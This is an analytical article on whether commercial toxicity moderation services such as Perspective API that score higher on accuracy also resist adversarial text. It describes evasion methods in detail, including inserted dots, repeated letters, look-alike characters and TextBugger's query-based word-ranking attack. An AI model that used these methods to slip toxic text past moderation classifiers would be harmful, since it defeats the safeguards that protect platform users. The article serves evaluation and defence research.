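# Does higher accuracy on toxic content detection imply robustness to adversarial text? Evidence from commercial moderation services

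## What accuracy and robustness measure in a moderation service

A moderation service is a commercial system that labels text as toxic or safe, or gives it a toxicity score. Newspapers, game companies and firms that run chatbots send text to the service over an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and act on the result. Examples include Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed it.

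Buyers often judge these services by accuracy, the share of test texts that a service labels correctly. The test texts are usually clean, meaning that nobody has altered them to fool a detector. But users whose insults keep getting removed will eventually try spelling them differently. Adversarial text is text altered so that a detector misjudges it but human readers still recognize it as toxic. Robustness is how little a detector's performance on toxic text drops when that text is altered in a specified way.

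Whether accuracy implies robustness depends partly on the services and partly on how accuracy and robustness are measured. Even papers that report the same metric, such as "attack success rate," can divide by different totals.

### From a score to a decision

Google defines toxicity, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service returns a number between 0 and 1, which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API* as a toxicity probability. According to notes from Google's documentation, reproduced by the third-party moderation tool ModsysML, Google trains its models on the share of human raters who found a comment toxic. If 6 out of 10 raters did, the training label is 0.6. A score of 0.9 therefore predicts that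 nine in ten readers would call the comment toxic. It doesn't measure how severe the comment is, so rudeness that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

Other services return results in different formats. OpenAI returns an overall true-or-false flag, a flag for each category (harassment, violence and so on) and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each category. Azure AI Content Safety assigns text a severity level of 0, 2, 4 or 6 (Microsoft, *Transparency Note*). An older Microsoft product, Azure Content Moderator, used a yes-or-no classification for each type of content (Microsoft, *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*).

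To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold above which software treats text as toxic. The Coral Project, which makes software for comment sections, has a plug-in that by default rejects any comment with a Perspective score above 0.8. Microsoft's default text filter for models in its catalogue blocks anything of medium severity or higher. The notes that ModsysML reproduces give the example of a small platform that publishes everything below 0.9 and holds the rest for a human moderator. They also advise against fully automated moderation with Perspective. OpenAI tells customers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy. A vendor's own threshold doesn't have to be 0.5. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35.

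A service's accuracy therefore depends on the threshold, the test set and the version of the model running at the time. Microsoft states in its note that no estimate of its product's accuracy applies universally, because the figure depends on the customer's use and data. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Google updated Perspective periodically without version numbers or disclosure.

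### Errors on clean text

Once a threshold is in place, every test text falls into one of four groups. Write TP (true positives) for toxic texts that the detector flags, FN (false negatives) for toxic texts that it misses, FP (false positives) for harmless texts that it flags, and TN (true negatives) for harmless texts that it leaves alone. Then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

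false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

One minus the detection rate is the miss rate, also known as the false negative rate.

Accuracy combines the detection rate, which is what matters to an attacker, with performance on harmless text, in proportions that depend on the test set. Suppose detector A misses 50 of 1,000 toxic comments and detector B misses 200, while each wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless comments. On these 2,000 comments, A's accuracy is 95% and B's is 87.5%. If only one comment in twenty is toxic, A's accuracy stays at 95% but B's rises to 94.25%, because both detectors do equally well on the harmless comments that make up most of the test. A program that never flags anything would also score 95% on this second test. Readers therefore need to know how much of a high accuracy score came from toxic text before they can use it to judge robustness.

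### What an attacker can see

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a successful attack on a detector F. If x is a clean text with true label y, an altered text x′ is a successful attack when F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y, and people perceive x and x′ as the same. The detector must have been right about the clean text, because a person whose comment already gets through has no reason to change it. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) use a formula that a computer can check instead of human perception. They require S(x, x′) ≥ ε, where S measures how similar in meaning the two texts are and ε is a minimum that the experimenter sets. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, compared the lists, and set ε to 0.8.

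Attacks on commercial services are nearly always black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees the service's outputs but doesn't know the model or its training data. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit text and read back a label or a confidence score, within the vendor's quotas and fees. A score is more useful to the attacker than a label. If an alteration lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.85, the text still counts as toxic, but the attacker has learned that the change helped. A label alone wouldn't show this progress, because it doesn't change until the attack succeeds. An ordinary commenter on a newspaper's website gets even less information, because they see only whether their comment appeared. They can get around this if the vendor will give or sell them their own account.

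Attackers can use this access in two ways. In a query-based attack, they repeatedly change a text and submit it to the target service, using each reply to choose the next change, so that the final text fits that service's weaknesses. In a transfer attack, they instead make texts that fool another model, typically one running on their own computer, and then submit those texts to the service. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) used transfer attacks in *TaeBench*, running 25 attack recipes against three toxicity models of their own and sending the results to other detectors.

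Transfer attacks get around quotas and make services easier to compare, because every service is tested on the same texts. They are weaker, though, than attacks that query each service directly. In the TextBugger experiments, texts made against local models fooled five toxicity detectors 23 to 54% of the time, compared with 58 to 82% for direct attacks. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a determined person with an account could evade the service. The shared texts can also be harder for some services for reasons unrelated to general robustness, such as a service's resemblance to the model the texts were made to fool.

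### Losses under attack

Suppose that an attacker goes to work on the 950 toxic comments that detector A caught, and gets 600 of them past it. Two measures describe the result:

attack success rate = texts detected when clean that escape after alteration / texts detected when clean

evasion rate = all altered toxic texts that go unflagged / all altered toxic texts

For A, the attack success rate is 600/950, or 63.2%. The evasion rate is 650/1,000, or 65%, because it also counts the 50 comments that A missed unaltered, which the attacker can post without changes. Here is the same calculation for B and for C, another imaginary detector that performs exactly like B on clean text.

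| Detector | Accuracy (half the test toxic) | Toxic comments missed when clean | Lost to the attack | Attack success rate | Missed in all | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50 of 1,000 | 600 of 950 | 63.2% | 650 | 65% |
| B | 87.5% | 200 of 1,000 | 240 of 800 | 30% | 440 | 44% |
| C | 87.5% | 200 of 1,000 | 480 of 800 | 60% | 680 | 68% |

Detector A is more accurate than detector B but much weaker under attack. A buyer who chose A for its accuracy would let through 650 toxic comments, compared with 440 for B. The definitions of accuracy and robustness allow this, because accuracy measures how a detector classifies the texts in a test set, and an attacker looks for texts outside that set.

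A and C show something more awkward. By attack success rate A does worse than C (63.2% against 60%), while by evasion rate C does worse than A (68% against 65%). Neither figure is wrong. Attack success isolates what the alteration did, and evasion tells the platform how much toxic text ends up on the page. If d is the detection rate on clean text and a is the attack success rate, and texts that were missed when clean stay missed, the two fit together like this:

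evasion rate = 1 − d(1 − a)

The second condition can fail in a transfer test, because an alteration may happen to raise a previously missed text's score above the threshold. The tester then just counts the unflagged texts.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Chai and colleagues distinguish attack success from "after-attack metrics", which also count texts that the detector misclassified before they were altered. Zhu and colleagues define "attack success rate" as the number of successful attacks divided by all attacks, and note that this is the miss rate on their altered texts, so it is the evasion rate. Their percentages can't be compared directly with a success rate that excludes the initial misses, just as A's 65% can't be compared directly with C's 60%.

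Attack success is also biased against a more sensitive detector, which catches borderline comments that the other misses. These comments sit close to the threshold, so a small change can push them below it. Some of A's 600 losses may be comments that B missed even before the attack. A tester can check this by counting only comments that both detectors caught when clean, but this requires results for each text, not just the totals.

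### Detectors that flag too much, and attacks that destroy the insult

A detector that flags every text resists every attack. Its detection rate is 100% and its attack success and evasion rates are zero, but it is useless because its false positive rate is also 100%. Real systems over-flag to a lesser degree. Among the detectors that Zhu and colleagues attacked, NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling chatbots that they ran with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, missed the fewest altered toxic texts, 8.94% of those built from Wikipedia discussion comments. It also flagged 60.30% of the altered harmless texts from the same source. They had altered those harmless texts to provoke false alarms, so the rate for ordinary comments would presumably be lower. Even so, the low miss rate alone is not a good reason to call the system robust.

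A detector that catches very little can also look robust. For example, a detector that flags only the 100 most blatant of 1,000 toxic comments and loses 5 of them to an attack would have an attack success rate of 5%, far lower than that of A, B or C, but an evasion rate of 90.5%. A fair comparison reports the clean detection rate and the false positive rate alongside any result under attack, because a vendor could make its detector look more robust just by lowering the threshold. Ideally, it also sets each detector's threshold so that the false positive rates match.

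The altered texts also need checking, because an attack may remove the toxicity, in which case the detector is right to let the text through. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a comment about idiots who post examples of their stupidity on Facebook became one about organisations that post examples of their achievements, and the attack program recorded this as a success. Several of their 25 attack recipes already required a minimum computed similarity between the original and altered texts, so a similarity score alone is not a sufficient check. Human annotators, looking at samples of 200 texts, judged 88.53% of the altered texts to be still toxic before automatic filtering and 94.17% after it. The filtering removed more than two thirds of the collection.

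An error of that size can change a ranking. If human readers check A's 600 losses and find that 69 of them (11.5%) are no longer toxic, the attack has succeeded on 531 of 950 comments, or 55.9%. If all of C's losses are still toxic, A then does better than C on attack success too.

Human readers should also label the clean texts, since people disagree about those too. Li and colleagues gave clean and altered film reviews and Wikipedia comments to 297 paid annotators, who agreed with the original label for 95.5% of the clean texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Most of the roughly five points of disagreement on the altered texts was therefore already present in the clean texts, and without that comparison all of it would have been attributed to the attack.

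### Three claims in one question

"Does higher accuracy imply robustness?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

"Imply" can mean that accuracy guarantees robustness, so a sufficiently accurate service cannot lose much under attack. One counterexample refutes this. The arithmetic of A and B shows that a counterexample is possible, and Perspective is a real one. In the TextBugger experiments, it had 98.7% accuracy, but the attack had a 60.1% success rate.

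A buyer with five quotations on the desk probably has a weaker claim in mind, namely that more accurate services tend to be more robust. No single service can confirm or refute a tendency. One needs a sample of services, all tested on the same clean texts and under the same attack, and some way to say how closely the two orderings agree. The usual measure is rank correlation, also called Spearman's rho. Rank n services by accuracy and again by robustness, let d now stand for the difference between a service's two ranks, and compute

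ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. (The formula assumes that no two services tie. With ties, one gives the tied services their average rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks.)

Suppose five services rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by accuracy and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by robustness. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orderings of five services, 16 give a ρ of at least 0.8 in either direction, so chance alone would produce a result this strong 13% of the time. It would produce a ρ of at least 0.5 in either direction 45% of the time. With five services, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant at the customary 5% level. With ten, the threshold falls to about 0.65, but an observed ρ of 0.5 is still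 compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. These calculations also treat the services as independent draws from a larger population. In practice, researchers test the services they can get access to, and several may have been trained on the same public datasets.

The choice of measure can by itself create a correlation between accuracy and robustness. If attacks succeed against every service exactly 60% of the time, whatever its detection rate, then by the formula for evasion, a service that catches 80% of clean toxic text has an evasion rate of 68%, and one that catches 95% has a rate of 62%. Better detection goes with less evasion, although no service resists alteration better than another. Measuring the drop in detection rate in percentage points reverses the correlation, because the weaker service has only 80 points to lose and drops 48, while the stronger one drops 57. A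 study that reports a link between accuracy and robustness has to specify which of these measures it used.

Vendors regularly announce accuracy improvements. OpenAI, for example, told developers that its latest moderation model was more accurate across forty languages than the previous one. Testing whether such an improvement also makes a service more robust requires attacking the same service before and after the change, at the same false positive rate. Comparing different vendors can't isolate the effect of an upgrade, because they also differ in training data, model design and thresholds. The new version also needs a fresh attack. Texts made by querying the old version target that version's weaknesses, so reusing them is a transfer attack, which tends to overstate the new version's robustness. If a vendor replaces a model without keeping the old version available, outsiders can no longer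 test the old version and must rely on any results published while it was available.

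## Google's Perspective API, attacked and retested since 2017

Researchers have attacked Perspective repeatedly since Jigsaw launched it in 2017. Their results can help examine whether the service became harder to fool as Jigsaw improved it.

### Nine phrases altered by hand

Jigsaw's demonstration website let anyone type a phrase and see its toxicity score, and it offered sample comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting comments from these samples and altered the insults by hand, putting a dot between two letters, spacing the letters out, repeating a letter or swapping two. They could see only the score, so they tried changes until it fell.

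The nine comments scored between 79% and 91% before they were altered, averaging 85%. Afterwards they scored between 2% and 20%, averaging 14%. The lowest score went to a comment that called people stupid, with one dot added.

If altering a word lowered one phrase's score, the same alteration was likely to lower the score of another phrase containing that word. An attacker could therefore compile a list of altered insults once and reuse it. Ordinary commenters, who never see a score, could also copy a spelling that worked for somebody else.

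Hosseini and colleagues also found false positives. They negated the same nine comments, mostly by adding "not", so that a comment calling people idiots now said they were not idiots. The negated comments still had an average toxicity score of 76%. Negation lowered scores by about 9 points on average, compared with about 72 for misspelling. At a threshold of 50%, the February 2017 version of Perspective would have flagged all nine negated comments while missing all nine misspelled insults.

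The experiment proves that Perspective could be fooled badly, but nine successes out of nine don't establish how often, because Hosseini and colleagues chose the phrases to show a variety of insults and errors and don't say how many attempts each one took. They also observed that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to insults misspelled at random, so some typos evidently failed to fool it. They had no annotators check the altered phrases, although a familiar insult with a dot inside it is still readable, and they didn't measure accuracy on ordinary comments.

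They suggested three defences. The first was adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled altered texts to the training data, but they doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. The second was to run a spelling checker first, at the risk of more false alarms. The third was to block users temporarily after several failed attempts.

### Random alterations and a filter to undo them

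Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tested the weakness on a larger scale. They took the 24 sample comments on the website that scored above 60% and used a program to generate 1,000 altered versions of each comment at each of two intensities. The program replaced letters in the insults with look-alike symbols, inserted punctuation or spaces, and repeated letters. It chose these changes at random, without using Perspective's replies.

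The average score of the altered versions was below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lower intensity and for 22 at the higher intensity. These are averages for each comment, so they don't give the share of altered texts that escaped detection. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano acknowledge that some of the heavily altered versions would have been hard for people to read.

Their defence was a filter that runs before Perspective scores a comment. It finds strings that approximately match an entry in a list of toxic terms and replaces them with the normal spelling. With the filter, average scores at the lower intensity came back to within 0.03 of the original for all but three comments, and the largest gap was 0.15. At the higher intensity, the largest gap was 0.26. The filter about doubled the processing time.

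These results are probably too favourable to the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the filter's list from the insults in the same 24 comments and generated the alterations with a scheme from Rojas-Galeano's earlier work on the filter. The filter would not have repaired an insult missing from the list. They also didn't test it on harmless comments, where an approximate match could turn an innocent word into an insult.

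The paper also compares Perspective's scores from February and September 2017. In February the 24 unaltered comments scored between 0.67 and 0.95, with four below 0.75. By September nearly all scored close to 1.0, and the lowest were around 0.9. Scores for negated comments had dropped, though most stayed above 0.5. Perspective had thus improved on both kinds of normally spelled text. At a threshold of 0.75 it now caught all 24 insulting comments, but for 23 of them the altered versions scored below the threshold on average. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano had no February scores for the altered versions, so resistance to alteration may also have improved, but it was still poor in September.

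### An attack prepared on another model

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, attacked Perspective without querying it to choose their changes. They trained their own toxicity model on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, released by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Access to this model's inner workings let them calculate which single-letter replacement would do most to make it misjudge a comment. They repeated the calculation on thousands of toxic comments and trained a second neural network to imitate the choices. This network altered new comments 19 to 39 times faster than the original procedure.

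Gil and colleagues picked 136 toxic comments at random, altered each one until their own model no longer classified it as toxic, and submitted the results to Perspective. An average of five letter changes per comment lowered the average toxicity score from 0.90 to 0.67. They counted a score above 0.7 as toxic, one below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything in between as uncertain. By that standard, 42% of the comments moved from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic.

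The count depends heavily on the 0.7 threshold. A comment that fell from 0.72 to 0.69 would count as a successful attack, although a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still catch it. But this was a transfer attack, and an attacker who queried Perspective directly would probably have done better.

Gil and colleagues also checked whether the altered comments were still toxic. They showed 150 sentences to five annotators, who called 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. A loss of toxic meaning therefore explains little of the drop in scores. The check is imperfect because the annotators saw sentences from a slightly different version of the attack than the one used on Perspective.

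The average score fell by 72 points in the 2017 experiment and by 23 in this one, but the smaller drop doesn't show that Perspective had become more robust, because the methods differed. Hosseini and colleagues chose their phrases and watched the scores as they worked, while Gil and colleagues sampled comments at random and prepared their changes on another model.

### Old attacks rescored in 2022

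A more direct comparison is to submit the same altered text to a later version of the service. Ye, Le and Lee did this in 2022 with four published examples and reported the results in *NoisyHate* (2023). Two examples came from Hosseini and colleagues, one from Gil and colleagues, and one from a 2019 paper by Brown and colleagues, who had respelled a politician's name with accented and Greek letters and left the insult intact.

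| Source of the example | Alteration | Original comment, when published | Altered comment, when published | Altered comment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Letter repeated in an insult | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Dot inserted in an insult | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Gil and colleagues | Letter replaced in a swear word | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Brown and colleagues | Letters replaced in a name | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

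All four scores rose a great deal, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 would now catch all these comments. A site with the 0.7 threshold that Gil and colleagues used would still miss their example. At 0.8, the default in the Coral Project's plug-in, a site would also miss the example from Brown and colleagues.

Ye and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that Perspective's developers built defences against such attacks. That may be right, but possible fixes differ in how much they protect against untried alterations. Jigsaw could have trained Perspective on these particular misspellings, which had been public for years, but that might not help with other misspellings of the same words. It could have added a step that deletes stray punctuation and collapses repeated letters, which would counter those two tricks in any insult but not look-alike symbols. Or it could have switched to a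 model that handles unusual spellings better in general, which would give some protection against many kinds of alteration.

A tester could distinguish these explanations by altering the same words in new ways and other words in the old ways, but Ye and colleagues' comparison includes neither test. It also has only four examples, which were not a random sample of old attacks. Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as a repair. Even if only 47% of all old attacks had been repaired, a random sample of four would all be repaired about one time in twenty.

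The number of possible spellings also makes these attacks hard to block. A six-letter insult has 4⁶ = 4,096 spellings if each letter can stay as it is or become one of three look-alikes. If an attacker can also put a dot in any of the five gaps between letters, there are 4,096 × 2⁵ = 131,072. Some would be unreadable, but an attacker needs only one that works. Fixing one example blocks that spelling. Whether the fix also blocks thousands of others depends on how Jigsaw made it, which can't be determined from the score.

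A general rise in Perspective's scores by 2022 is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one. Ye and colleagues' comparison can't rule it out because it has no 2022 scores for the unaltered comments. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 prompts, the opening halves of sentences from web pages, whose original Perspective scores dated from before September 2020. They reported the results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (Pozzobon and colleagues give the drop as 49%, though these counts work out at 46%.) Only 232 prompts had moved the other way. Since scores on ordinary text had fallen, scores on the old attack examples probably rose because Perspective had become better at detecting toxicity in them.

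The same shift complicates any before-and-after test of robustness. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged almost twice as many of the same texts in 2020 as in 2023. If a tester had measured the evasion rate of altered texts in both years, the later version might have looked weaker just because its scores were lower overall. Matching the false positive rates would require scoring the same harmless comments on both dates. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Google that would explain the largest changes they saw, some of which happened within months.

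### A model that reads characters

Jigsaw ran its own controlled comparison. Many language models split text into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelled insult may reach the model as a string of unfamiliar pieces. Lees and colleagues built a model without a fixed vocabulary, called UTC (Unified Toxic Content Classification). It reads the bytes that encode each character and learns during training how to combine neighbouring bytes into larger units.

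The comparison used AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On English comments from Perspective's own traffic, UTC scored 0.977 and the existing Perspective model 0.974. Custom mBERT, whose fixed vocabulary of 200,000 word pieces Jigsaw had built from its collection of comments, scored highest at 0.982. A small version of Google's general-purpose mT5 model scored 0.969.

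Lees and colleagues then randomly replaced letters in a public set of English comments with look-alike characters or strings, and sometimes deleted vowels. They raised the probability of changing each letter from 0 to 50% in steps of ten percentage points and gave the models no extra training. All four models did about equally well on the unaltered comments. They all got worse as the probability rose, but UTC did best at every level above zero.

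Custom mBERT was the most accurate of the four on clean English traffic, but UTC handled altered text better. Lees and colleagues credit UTC's design, which is plausible because both models had trained on Jigsaw's comment collection and the same labelled data. They differed in other ways, though, including size and some of the text used in early training, and the gap between them on clean text was small. A buyer who saw only the clean results would have had no reason to expect UTC to do better on altered text.

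Lees and colleagues also trained UTC on comments altered at the 30% level, and its AUC recovered fully, to 0.860. With the same training, the small mT5 model recovered to 0.845, still 0.021 below its result on unaltered text. But both models were tested on the same kind of alteration they had been trained on, so the recovery doesn't show how they would handle unfamiliar substitutions.

The test also chose its substitutions at random, whereas an attacker would look for ones that work. Lees and colleagues state that they weren't trying to reproduce realistic attacks. Another limit is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If altering the comments lowered every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 would miss more toxic comments.

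The test on altered text also didn't measure the service that most English-language customers were using. It used a smaller version of UTC, and only in English. On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw deployed a larger version for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. English and the other existing languages kept their old models, although Jigsaw planned to move them to UTC eventually. Because Jigsaw released updates without version numbers, outsiders can't tell whether UTC or an improved older model scored the four English examples in 2022.

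### Alterations that users wrote

For NoisyHate's main test, Ye and colleagues used misspellings that people had posted on social media. They started with comments that Jigsaw's annotators had labelled toxic. In each one, they used a language model to find the word that contributed most to the comment's toxicity score, then replaced it with one of these misspellings. The misspellings repeated or omitted letters, swapped in special characters, or mixed upper and lower case, sometimes spelling a second word in capitals, as in "repubLIEcans". Paid workers checked whether each altered sentence looked like something a person would write, and 1,339 of the original 2,120 passed.

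Every comment in Ye and colleagues' set is toxic, so the accuracy they report is a detection rate. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the unaltered comments and 67.2% of the altered ones, an evasion rate of 32.8%. If it also missed the altered versions of all the comments it had originally missed, the alterations hid about 17% of the comments it had originally caught.

They also tested versions of two publicly available language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify tweets. RoBERTa had the best detection rate on clean text, 91.5%, and Perspective had the worst. On altered text, Perspective came first, BERT second with 55.7%, and RoBERTa last, a drop of at least 35 points for RoBERTa. The order doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the detection rate fell by about 6 points for Perspective, 15 for BERT and 21 for RoBERTa.

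The test included no harmless comments, so it did not measure false positives. RoBERTa may have caught more unaltered insults partly because it flagged more of everything, in which case its 91.5% would not indicate higher accuracy. But flagging more should also have helped it on the altered comments, where it did worse than Perspective.

Ye and colleagues changed only one word per comment and never checked Perspective's score to find a better spelling. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that a more aggressive attack with similar material reduced Perspective's precision to 12%. It drew on more than 600,000 altered spellings collected from text that people had written online. Precision normally means the share of flagged texts that are really toxic, so this number isn't comparable with NoisyHate's 67.2%. It does suggest that the repairs visible in the four old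 examples left many other spellings that worked. Newly invented spellings would be a harder test, because Jigsaw has used comments from Perspective's traffic as training data and was most likely to have seen the spellings already in circulation.

NoisyHate also gives some idea of how well the spelling-checker defence from 2017 would work. Ye and colleagues ran four spelling correctors on the altered words, and none handled every kind of alteration well. The best, based on Google Search's suggestions, restored 75.5% of the words, and the worst restored 58.3%. Nearly all of the best corrector's successes with mixed-case words were easy, because the test ignored capital letters. It restored only 32.2% of words with special characters. A simple word-by-word program restored 80.9% of those, but only about half of the words with repeated or missing letters.

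### Retesting before the shutdown

Perspective will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026, so only people who already have access can still test it, within their existing quotas.

Someone with access to Perspective could still fill some of the gaps in its history. The 48,000 altered comments from Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano are public, and so are the NoisyHate sentences. Scoring both sets, along with the unaltered originals and a sample of harmless comments, would show how the final version handles alterations that earlier versions scored in 2017 and 2022. But it is too late to compare the versions at the same false positive rate, because the earlier ones are no longer available and nobody appears to have scored a matching set of harmless comments at the time.

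After the shutdown, researchers will have only Perspective's recorded scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to compare a new detector with Perspective on the same texts. But they won't be able to check how Perspective would have handled an alteration that nobody tried before the shutdown.

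## Five toxicity detectors under one attack: the TextBugger study

Finding out whether more accurate services are also more robust requires testing several services, not just Perspective. In 2018, Li and colleagues attacked five toxicity detectors with TextBugger, a program that automatically alters text. They compared it with DeepWordBug, an earlier and weaker attack program, and tried both on ten services that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

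### How TextBugger alters a comment

TextBugger works with detectors that return a score. It splits a comment into sentences, submits each one separately and sets aside those that the detector considers harmless. Starting with the most toxic sentence, it removes one word at a time and measures how far the score falls. The importance of the word w_j in a sentence of m words is

C(w_j) = F(w_1, …, w_m) − F(w_1, …, w_(j−1), w_(j+1), …, w_m)

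where F is the detector's confidence that the text is toxic. The words that rank highest are mostly insults and swear words.

The program then works down the ranking. For each word, it tries up to five small changes: adding a space, dropping a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter, or replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the change that lowers the score most. The attack succeeds when the detector's label flips. It fails if the program runs out of words first, or if the altered comment's computed similarity to the original falls to 0.8.

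DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, also ranks words by their effect on the score. But it then changes letters at random, without checking which change works best.

### The comments and the human check

The test comments came from a Kaggle data science competition. They were Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled for six kinds of toxicity, which Li and colleagues merged into one category. The final set had 12,630 toxic comments and the same number of harmless ones, so a detector could not reach very high accuracy without catching toxic comments.

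Li and colleagues left out comments longer than 200 words and "abnormal" ones with many repeated characters. The second filter may have removed some insults that users stretched out on purpose. If so, the accuracy figures are slightly higher than they would be on unfiltered comments.

In the human check, annotators classified 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, against 95.5% of the clean ones, although every altered text in the sample had fooled a classifier. When asked to mark suspicious words, they found 30.1% of the program's changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts, so the changes were no more noticeable than ordinary errors.

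These figures also cover film reviews, however, and Li and colleagues give no separate result for toxic comments. In a later comparison in *Perturbations in the Wild*, human raters judged alterations based on real users' spellings 50% better than TextBugger's at preserving meaning and 40% better at passing for human writing. The two results are compatible because readers can recognise an insult in a sentence that looks odd to them.

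### Accuracy and losses

| Detector | Accuracy | TextBugger success | Words altered by TextBugger | DeepWordBug success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 33.5% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 61.8% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 58.2% | 5.7% | 31.8% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 74.5% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 53.1% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 79.3% |

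Perspective was 14.4 percentage points more accurate than fastText but showed no more resistance to TextBugger, which succeeded slightly more often against Perspective than against fastText. The 1.9-point difference in success rate is too small to show that fastText was more robust. Li and colleagues don't say how many comments they attacked on each service, but even if they used every toxic comment in a fifth of the data (about 2,500), chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

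These percentages are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues never define "success rate", so it is unclear how they counted comments that a detector had missed before the attack. The published procedure checks only whether the label is wrong after a change, so it could count a missed comment as a success after one trivial edit.

Their other results indicate that this didn't happen. As a baseline, they altered a random 10% of the words in texts given to three of their own models. On the Kaggle comments, these alterations succeeded 0.5 to 1.4% of the time, although the models had mislabelled 6.5 to 11.5% of the clean comments. Counting those errors as successes would have given much higher rates. The misclassified texts can't have been included in the total as failed attacks either. TextBugger had a 100% success rate on film reviews against Amazon's sentiment service, which had misclassified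 about a quarter of the clean reviews. If the total had included those reviews without counting them as successes, the rate could not have exceeded about 75%. The figures are therefore almost certainly strict attack success rates, covering only texts that the detector had classified correctly.

Perspective compares better on the evasion rate, which adds the initial misses. Li and colleagues don't report how each detector's errors divided between toxic and harmless comments. If they divided evenly, each detector's detection rate would equal its accuracy, and the evasion rates would be 60.6% for Perspective, 64.8% for fastText, 67.4% for IBM, 76.5% for Aylien and 87.0% for ParallelDots. Perspective's rate would then be the lowest, but its advantage over fastText would come entirely from missing fewer toxic comments before the attack.

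### The rank correlation

Li and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation between accuracy and robustness, but their figures are enough to work one out. Rank the detectors from most to least accurate, and from lowest to highest TextBugger success rate:

| Detector | Accuracy rank | Resistance rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| IBM | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
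| fastText | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Aylien | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ParallelDots | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × (25 − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

Of the 120 possible orderings, 14 give a ρ of 0.7 or more and another 14 give −0.7 or less. A correlation at least this strong would therefore occur by chance nearly one time in four (exact two-sided p = 28/120 ≈ 0.23).

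The 0.7 correlation also depends on the two least accurate detectors, which were also the least robust. For Perspective, IBM and fastText alone, the correlation is −0.5. Three detectors with such similar attack success rates can't establish a negative relationship, but a buyer choosing among them would have learned nothing useful about robustness from their accuracy.

DeepWordBug gives the same correlation with a different ranking. IBM is the most resistant by a wide margin, with an attack success rate of 9.1%, followed by fastText and Perspective. The squared rank differences are 4 for Perspective and 1 each for IBM and fastText, which again add up to 6. Against TextBugger, which makes similar kinds of change but selects them more carefully, IBM was slightly weaker than fastText and Perspective, with an attack success rate of 61.8%. A single robustness figure for IBM's classifier would therefore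 be misleading.

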